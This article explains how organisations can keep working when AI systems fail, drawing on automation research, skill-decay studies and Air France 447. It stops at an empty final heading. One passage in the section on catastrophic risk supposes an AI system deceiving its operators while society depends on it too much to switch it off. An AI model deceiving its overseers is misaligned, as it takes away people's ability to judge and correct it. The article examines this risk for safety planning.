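# Human fallback competence and deskilling: could society still operate if its AI failed?

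## What is a human fallback for AI?

A human fallback for AI is a way for people to keep a task going when the AI system that normally does it stops working, goes wrong or loses their trust. Banks, hospitals, software companies and public agencies now give AI systems work that their own staff used to do. Researchers in industrial automation, medical education, financial regulation, AI safety and other fields study whether the staff could take that work back.

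Programmers faced a mild form of this question on 3 September 2026, when the AI services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed during the same few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic attributed Claude's failure to an infrastructure problem, OpenAI blamed a routing error for part of ChatGPT's, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause. Many programmers now work through coding agents, AI programs that write and edit software on instruction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, pointed out that a developer whose agent had stopped could not simply switch to another, because the obvious alternatives had stopped too.

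A software team in that position can wait, turn to other work or write the code itself. *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, a summary of press coverage of two other stoppages, describes many developers turning to tasks other than coding. This does little harm for an afternoon, and Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report on the September outage, noted that the world had not stopped. If an outage lasted a month, the team would have to write the code itself. It would then need fallback competence, which is the ability of people and organisations to do a task to an acceptable standard without the AI that normally does it. The September outage lasted three hours, which is short enough to wait out, so it is poor evidence of how much of this ability programmers still have.

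An acceptable standard can be well below the one that people reach with the AI. A team that ships forty changes a week with an agent might ship only eight without it, and that is still a sound fallback if eight are enough to repair faults and keep customers' data safe. British financial regulators already require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for every important service, meaning the most disruption they could tolerate, and to show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms should do the same for the AI systems those services depend on, and that many probably do not.

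### The four components

To have fallback competence, an organisation needs enough skilled people, tools and records that work without the AI, and a practised procedure for switching over. It can lose any one of these and keep the others, so even a team of gifted programmers can lack fallback competence.

For the software team, individual skill means reading, writing and repairing code, including code that an agent wrote. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on companies that replace workers with AI, also counts abilities that are less visible than finishing routine tasks, namely diagnosing faults nobody has seen before, knowing a system's history and training the next generation. These abilities can decline for months while an agent's output still looks fine, and managers often notice the loss only when something breaks.

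A fallback can fail because too few workers remain, even if they are all skilled. Shelby describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The firm has a fallback as long as its contact centre could absorb all the calls, but would lose it if managers saw idle staff and cut the centre below the size that a full handover requires. Expertise can also shrink to a single person without anyone noticing. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) warn in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that a team may look well coordinated while every difficult case goes to the same specialist.

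Tools and records are easy to overlook because they are not human. In another of Shelby's examples, a firm that screens payments with a rules engine, a program that applies fixed rules, replaces it with a machine-learning model. If the firm then scraps the engine, its analysts may know exactly what a suspicious payment looks like but have no way to screen the volume of payments. A failure can also damage records. During an outage on 29 September 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) warned that the service might not have saved some messages from the previous hour. A programmer whose only notes on a half-finished change were in unsaved messages would have had to reconstruct them.

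The procedure for switching over covers who decides to switch, who takes which work, and in what order. It has to work when time is short and, as Liu and colleagues note, when the person best able to help is busy elsewhere. It must also give somebody the authority to pause the AI, because spotting a fault achieves little if nobody may act on it. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The human path counts only if the firm staffs it, keeps those people competent to work without the AI, and practises it often enough to keep it working. Shelby uses the term fictional fallback for a path that has decayed. The contact centre and the rules engine are invented examples, so they show that a fallback can have some components and lack others, but not how often this happens.

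### Losing a skill and never having had it

Deskilling is a person's loss of a skill through lack of practice. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, give both this meaning and an older one, a reduction in the skill that a task requires. The two often occur together but don't have to. When a computer starts checking for drug interactions, a pharmacist's task becomes easier immediately, but the pharmacist may keep the old knowledge for years. Only the loss of a person's skill directly affects fallback competence.

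Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because AI did the work during the learning period. Most writing on it so far comes from medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* lists it alongside deskilling and mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the AI's mistakes and learns to reason badly. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, uses "upskilling inhibition" for a similar problem, in which trainees who always receive a solution miss the difficult cases they would have learned from, and a generation of clinicians may end up less prepared to work without AI.

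A programmer who has let a skill lapse can refresh it, but one who never learned it must start from the beginning and may need a teacher who did. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people with how they performed earlier. To detect never-skilling, they must compare beginners who trained with AI against beginners who trained without it. A profession can also lose its fallback competence without any of its members getting worse at the job, because skilled people retire and their successors never learned the skills.

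In both cases, the relevant measure is unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI switched off. Ordinary productivity figures do not measure this. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. These results do not show whether the writers' own ability improved, held steady or declined. Liu and colleagues propose tracking both assisted and unaided performance over months. If both rise, the AI may be teaching its users. If assisted performance rises while unaided performance falls, the fallback is eroding even though productivity figures are improving.

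Resilience is broader than fallback competence. It is the ability to keep a minimum service going through a failure and recover afterwards, whether through people or other means. Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what could replace them. A firm can swap a "substitutable" system for another model or supplier. A "degradable" system has a slower or cruder backup, such as manual work or fixed rules. An "irreducible" system has no backup, so the service goes down with the AI. A second AI supplier is often the cheapest form of resilience, and on most days it would have kept the software team working. But on 3 September both suppliers would have failed if the team had chosen them from the three affected companies, which is one reason to keep a fallback that relies on people.

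### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is that the AI becomes unavailable, for example because of a broken data centre, an expired contract or a court order. Everyone affected knows at once that it has happened. People then have to take over the task from the automated system, usually at short notice, which is called manual reversion. This requires enough people who can start quickly and keep going for as long as the AI is unavailable. Even in this simple case they may start slowly, because someone who has been monitoring the system instead of doing the task may be "out of the loop", meaning they have lost track of what the system was doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to leave people ill-equipped to step in when they must.

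An AI system can also stay available but give wrong answers without anyone noticing. When this happens gradually, Shelby calls it "silent degradation", and gives the example of a lender that uses a model to decide on loan applications, then expands to customers unlike those whose records it used to build the model. The model still scores every application on time and the dashboards show no problem, but its decisions get steadily worse. Because no alarm sounds, nobody reverts to manual decisions. A fully staffed contact centre and a well-rehearsed switching procedure don't help until somebody notices that the answers are bad, which takes human judgement while the AI is running and appears to be doing well.

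People do not reliably catch AI errors. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem is not specific to AI. Practice with AI does not clearly fix it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors and stayed just as confident. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) argues that reducing people to passive monitors makes them complacent and less aware of the situation. An organisation that rehearses only outages will therefore learn little about its ability to catch a plausible wrong answer. Shelby's partly technical remedy is for a firm to test the system regularly against cases with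 known answers, and to decide beforehand what level of error counts as a failure.

In the remaining case, the AI is working, perhaps very well by most measures, but people must switch it off because they cannot trust it. Investigators may have found that it discriminates, that an attacker has tampered with it, or that it pursues goals its operators did not intend. Somebody then has to decide to switch it off while it is still delivering a service that customers want, and nobody can promise when it will return. The people who take over may also inherit its past decisions. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a study of what remains after organisations withdraw AI systems, points out that risk scores and classifications often stay in the files as if they were facts, so staff return to manual work with records they can no longer rely on.

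In Frimpong's best-documented case, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm between 2013 and 2019 to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. After the administration stopped using the algorithm, officials still had years of redress ahead of them, and in 2021 government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong also argues that the human judgement an AI system displaced does not return by itself once the system is gone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The study's other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it had learned to mark down women's applications. No independent account exists of how Amazon's recruiters chose candidates afterwards,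 and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on them is an inference.

### Why the question reaches beyond ordinary continuity planning

Human fallback also matters to arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, where a system may still work but no longer be trusted. The simplest safeguard against a dangerous system is to switch it off, but this works only if people can bear the consequences. Suppose that hospitals, payment networks, power grids and food distribution all run on a few AI systems, that too few people remain who could run them otherwise, and that evidence emerges that one of the systems is deceiving its operators. Shutting it down would cause immediate and certain harm, while leaving it on would carry an uncertain future danger. A government might well leave it on, and might go on doing so as the evidence grew worse. This could happen even if the AI did not resist shutdown,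 because society's dependence on it would be enough to keep it running. Shelby's irreducible dependency is the same predicament in a single firm. Some versions of the argument also hold that a society could pass a point after which it could not rebuild the lost ability in time.

Most of the skills that earlier machines displaced, however, were never missed, and keeping them alive would have wasted effort. Engineers gave up the slide rule, navigators mostly gave up the sextant, and few people who drive to work could harness a horse. Some people in medicine take a similar view of AI. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* reports the view that some deskilling is an inevitable part of making care cheaper and more efficient, as it was with electronic health records and clinical guidelines. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative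 AI-enabled healthcare* describes benign paths as well as harmful ones, including one in which doctors hand over data extraction and spend the time on harder judgements and on their patients. The medical newsletter samirgrovermd argues that insisting people do a job by hand is inefficient where a safe, regulated, automated solution exists, and that never-skilling will almost certainly happen in some areas. On this view, the main task is to decide which skills to let go and which to keep at a basic level for safety.

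## Why does automation weaken the people meant to take over?

Industrial engineers met this problem decades before AI did office work. By the early 1980s, computers handled much of the routine control in chemical plants and similar industries, while human operators stayed on hand for emergencies. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced, even though the same systems take away the practice and knowledge operators would need to take over.

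### The argument of 1983

Bainbridge reasoned, without data, that the problem starts with designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient. These designers automate as much as possible, and the tasks they cannot work out how to automate stay with the operators. The operators' job becomes an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, often with little thought given to supporting it. Operators usually still have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

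Taking over requires manual skill. Studies in a 1974 collection by Edwards and Lees compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new setting. The experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its new level, while the inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge stated, without citing any study, that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. If so, an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the process no better than a novice. Such a person will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. And because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

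An operator who takes over must also diagnose the fault, which requires general knowledge of how the process behaves and a current picture of what it is doing. Bainbridge argued that people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, such as a school subject they have not touched since the exam. The current picture takes time to build, even for skilled operators. Control-room operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act at once has to decide with very little information.

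The argument that people are poor monitors had the firmest data. Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can reduce the need to watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also reasoned that nobody can check a computer's decisions as they happen if it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. She added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

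Later research on vigilance is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road also conflict.

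Finally, the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the plants were relying on skills that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have. This is never-skilling, though Bainbridge did not use the word. The paper gave no evidence for it, and little could have existed while the first generation was still at work. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

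### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have since pooled the evidence on a step for which Bainbridge gave no citation. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) analysed 178 results in which people learned a task, took a test, stopped practising and later took the test again. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

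People tested within a day had lost nothing. The average loss was about 1.0 standard deviation after gaps of one to seven days and about 1.3 after more than a year, although only three results covered gaps that long. The loss did not grow steadily in between, and was only about 0.65 after gaps of one to three months. The figures for each period came from different experiments on different tasks, so they do not show how any single skill fades over time. Overall, longer gaps tended to go with larger losses, but 88% of the data came from laboratories.

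Skill loss appears milder in job training. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap. No gap was longer than about six months.

The largest analysis so far, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures, flying and sports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for every month without practice, or roughly one standard deviation a year. Speed fell by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

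The older analysis, by Arthur and colleagues, also found that accuracy declined more than speed, with an average loss of 1.00 for accuracy and 0.32 for speed. This suggests that a rusty worker may keep up the pace while making more mistakes. Skill at cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, faded more than skill at physical ones, by 1.15 against 0.75. Skill at continuous tasks such as tracking a target appeared to fade faster than skill at fixed sequences such as pre-flight checks, the opposite of what earlier research had found. Arthur and colleagues suspected that this was because so many of the continuous tasks in their sample were cognitive.

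A change in conditions seemed to matter even more. People tested later in different conditions from their training lost about 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for those tested in the same conditions. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is still worrying for any fallback, because emergencies seldom resemble training conditions.

Real-world skills may fade more slowly than these averages imply. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, covers the same research as the 2025 analysis and separates laboratory tasks from real-world ones. Accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on the laboratory tasks but by only about 0.05 on the real-world ones. Skills also tended to last better when the tasks were more complex or when people could occasionally use the skills. Even so, the loss in a real occupation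 can be severe. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first aid and basic life support test two years after qualifying in those skills.

### Why relearning is quicker

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest experiments, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, learned to type over five months and retested the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. Tatel reports that the people in these early studies did worse at first after a break but took less time to relearn the skill than they had taken to learn it. Each study had only one or two subjects, usually the experimenters themselves.

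Psychologists have offered two main accounts of forgetting. The memory of a movement may weaken with disuse, or it may survive but be harder to retrieve because later learning interferes. In both cases some of the memory usually remains, and a few attempts can strengthen it or make it accessible again, whereas a beginner has to build it from nothing.

Relearning a skill quickly helps only people who have time to do it. A software team facing a month without its coding agent could spend the first week getting back into practice. Someone giving emergency resuscitation cannot, because the patient's survival may depend on the first few chest compressions. Tatel points out that researchers often average a person's score over several attempts, so quick relearning hides a poor first attempt. This may partly explain why 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation showed people performing better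 after the break than before it. Most of those results came from gaps of a week or less, when people may still have been learning.

### More automation, worse takeovers

If Bainbridge was right, people should cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more of the task. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, it might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers a drug. Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as more automated if it reached a later stage in this sequence or did more of the work within a stage.

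They then measured how closely people's performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from +1 (more automation always goes with better performance) to −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance). The average was +0.51 for routine work, across 16 studies, and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, across nine studies. So the systems that helped most with routine work tended to leave people worse off when those systems failed.

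The trade-off was sharpest when a machine chose the action as well as analysing information. In experiments that compared such systems with ones that only analysed information, the figure for routine work rose to +0.68 and the figure for breakdowns fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in deciding and acting where takeovers matter. They found no moderate degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

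These figures measure how consistent the pattern is, not how large, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The method also treated each difference as either statistically significant or absent, which discards small effects. The −0.90 is based on at most six experiments. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies, and some human-factors researchers doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, where systems behave in unforeseen ways.

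### Lost skill and lost awareness

Students who have only recently learned a task have not had time to lose the skill through disuse, so their difficulty after a breakdown more likely came from being out of the loop. Onnasch and colleagues found that awareness of the situation tended to fall as automation increased, but the average effect was only −0.29. Five of the 11 studies found a loss, four no change and two an improvement.

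Lost skill and lost awareness of what the system is doing are easy to confuse because both lead to a bad takeover. Skill fades over weeks and months, but awareness can go within a shift. A programmer who writes code by hand every weekend will keep the skill, but may still not understand a program that an AI agent has spent the past month rewriting. Someone who has followed every step of a process, on the other hand, may know exactly what is wrong but be too out of practice to fix it.

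Training restores lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

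Operators learn what a plant is currently doing by taking part in running it. Training cannot supply this knowledge, so operators who have not been taking part must catch up after a failure. Whether they can depends on how much time they have. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-drilled responses might give the operator some time. If a failure takes only seconds, even up-to-date knowledge of the plant would be useless. For such failures, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response or, if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, not building the plant.

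### When the machine does general cognitive work

Bainbridge's operators controlled physical processes, and most of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled gave people two or three set tasks at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and agents that produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review. People who use an agent from the start may never acquire the expertise needed to correct it. The paper presents this as a position backed by emerging evidence, and how far the older findings apply to AI agents is still a matter of inference.

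There are reasons to expect the effect to be stronger with AI. AI agents choose actions and carry them out, which takes them past the point where Onnasch and colleagues found that automation becomes more harmful. The skills they displace are largely cognitive and depend on accuracy, and both kinds faded fastest in the 1998 analysis. The range of tasks that AI takes over may matter most. A plant operator whose controls became automatic still wrote reports, planned work and solved other problems. A worker who gives all of these tasks to the same AI also loses the incidental practice they provided, and occasional practice is one of the few things that seem to slow skill loss.

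Other differences point the opposite way. Complex, real-world skills appear to last longer than laboratory ones. Much office work can also wait a few hours, which gives people time to understand it again. Bainbridge accepted that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they aren't rushed. Someone who breaks a problem down for an AI agent and judges the result is still practising part of the job, though perhaps not the part they would need in an outage.

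Most people who supervise AI today learned their work without it, just as the first monitors of automated plants had once run those plants by hand. Their ability to work without AI is therefore a poor guide to how well their successors will manage, and may overstate it.

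## What do Air France 447 and cockpit studies show?

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades, and flight recorders capture what they do when those systems disconnect. The best-known case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The evidence from the flight points more to skills the pilots had never properly learned than to skills they had lost, although people often cite the crash as proof that pilots who rely on automation forget how to fly. Simulator tests of other pilots suggest that hand-flying skills last fairly well, while the ability to keep track of the flight and diagnose faults declines more.

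### From autopilot to impact

The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from two recorders recovered from the seabed in May 2011. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC. Two copilots stayed at the controls. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring had 6,547.

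At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The aircraft measured its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, and ice crystals had probably blocked them. The speed shown on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not suddenly slowed.

The fault also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an A330, computers use a set of rules called a control law to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Under "normal law", the computers stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, they switched to an "alternate law" that lacked this protection. An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep.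 The air then stops flowing smoothly over the wings, and they lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The aircraft rolled to the right, and the pilot flying fought the roll with very large movements of the stick. The pilot also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. When the BEA simulated these first moments without any pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually but stayed close to its original altitude.

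At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings, then noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot set full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall.

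When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was back at about 35,000 feet and falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings that triggered it. This made the warning misleading, since lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and restart it, while raising the nose could silence it. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

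### Had the pilots forgotten how to fly?

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise was set shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots recalled that it produced none of the fault messages that appeared on flight 447. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude in this procedure or in flying by hand. Hand flying at that height takes small, precise movements, because the normal angle of attack is already close to the one that triggers the stall warning. The BEA listed the missing training among the factors that explain the accident. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, because the autopilot normally flew the cruise and the copilots' daily work did not teach them the skill either.

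The pilots' knowledge of stalls may have faded. They had covered stalls in basic training and again in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320. The flying pilot had qualified about five years earlier and the monitoring pilot about ten. Those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew that the warning was coming. Their refresher training did not cover stalls. The BEA noted that the procedure for a stall warning at take-off calls for full thrust with the nose about 12.5 degrees up, and suggested that the flying pilot might have clung to that figure at an altitude where it could not work.

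An internal Air France review cited by the BEA comes closer to the popular explanation. It found that long-haul and newly trained pilots sometimes had poor handling skills, and noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. Long-haul pilots get few chances to practise take-offs and landings. In the six months before the crash, the flying pilot had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, and the monitoring pilot had made nine. The BEA had no measurements showing that either copilot's handling had declined. Deskilling may have contributed, but the investigation did not establish that it did.

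The BEA examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitudes varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. In one case the false readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, whereas the initial icing on flight 447 disrupted each speed display for about a minute at most. The BEA found no sign that any of these other crews had followed the procedure for unreliable speeds either, and four had not recognised the problem. Crews who heard a stall warning in such incidents often doubted it.

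So poor preparation did not by itself make a crash likely. Flight 447 differed because the pilot at the controls kept raising the nose. The BEA thought surprise could explain why he first pulled back on the stick, but it could offer only possible reasons why he continued, such as a fixation on the roll or an earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

The takeover was also harder than it needed to be. Bainbridge had warned that people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and these pilots took over at night, in turbulence, with no clear statement of the fault. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences. An alarm other than the stall warning sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a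 pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and its bars indicated a climb when the stall warning began. The monitoring pilot could not easily see how the other pilot was moving the stick. Clearer displays might have helped these pilots recover, even with the same training.

### The criminal verdict of 2026

On 21 May 2026, nearly 17 years after the crash, the Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the lower court had found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident.

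The Cour d'appel de Paris held in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its list of faults, that Air France's training for this situation was either missing or unsuitable, and that the airline had made too little use of its crews' experience of similar icing in 2008 and 2009. It faulted Airbus for not displaying a message that explained the failure, not introducing a stall-recovery procedure before the accident, underrating the seriousness of the fault and informing airlines too slowly. The court rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

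The court and the aviation authorities disagreed on two points. The court cited experts who held that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but the BEA thought it was probably too late by the time the captain returned, at about that height. The court also blamed Airbus for rating the fault as "major" instead of the more serious "dangerous", but EASA, the European aviation regulator, had retested the fault in a simulator after the accident and confirmed the "major" rating.

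Airbus and Air France said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) says its appeal will raise legal questions. A finding of negligence, even if upheld, cannot show how much better a well-trained crew would have done.

### Which flying skills fade

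Researchers from NASA and two Californian institutions tested this kind of skill more directly in an experiment published in 2014. They put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route. All 16 said they had once received considerable training in flying by hand on basic instruments. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes while keeping the flight director on, but only two sometimes practised without either.

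Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The computer still supplied the route in these flights. An assistant in the other seat followed instructions but offered no advice. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or well off course. The table shows how often the pilots made these errors.

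| Phase and type of error | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways alignment with runway | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | not flown | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 0% |
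| Missed approach: course | not flown | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 6% |

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. The differences during the arrival and approach were not statistically significant, although 16 pilots are too few to rule out modest differences. The clearest problem came in the hectic missed approach, where pilots flying without the flight director missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

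The pilots did much worse when they also had to navigate without the computer, using radio beacons and charts. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, four did not set the correct final course, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to make descents they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Yet 15 could still tune the equipment to a beacon, and 15 could fly to one. The pilots mostly still knew how to operate the equipment, but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

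The researchers also disabled the automatic alerts and introduced three instrument faults. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. Another fault made every speed reading false, much like the fault on flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, the response that flight 447 had needed. Even so, half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

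This experiment is better evidence of deskilling than the crash. All the pilots remembered considerable training in navigating by beacon, and none still practised it, so disuse is a likely reason for their errors. But the researchers tested them only once and had no earlier scores to compare with. The pilots also had no colleague to catch their mistakes, as a real copilot might, so the error rates probably overstate the danger on a normal flight.

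About every two minutes during the flights, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suggested that pilots might preserve their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlation does not prove this, because pilots who concentrate poorly might make more errors no matter how they had used automation.

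Older studies found a similar pattern. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Their hand control had lasted surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues examined airline pilots' manual handling and recent flying experience, and found some rustiness but few errors serious enough to matter in operation. These results fit Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones.

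### How aviation changed its training

The BEA made 41 recommendations after the crash. It asked EASA to require regular practice in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. It also asked for surprises in simulator sessions, because pilots usually knew which failures to expect. Air France had already added a session in summer 2009 that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law, stall warnings and landing without speed readings. Airbus recommended high-altitude practice to airlines that September.

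In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Later that year it issued a rule that required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and other losses of control, and gave them until 2019 to comply.

It is hard to tell how much these changes improved pilots' skills. The BEA's list of changes up to 2012 includes new sessions and rules, but no test of crews before and after them. Accident figures cannot isolate the effect of training, because airlines and regulators also dealt with the probes. Air France had replaced all of its older-model probes by 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash, and soon began fitting another manufacturer's. A rarer fault would cause fewer crashes even if pilots were no better at handling it.

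More training may not be enough if it covers too few kinds of failure. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better on the three faults than those who did not. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

### Safer flying with a weaker fallback

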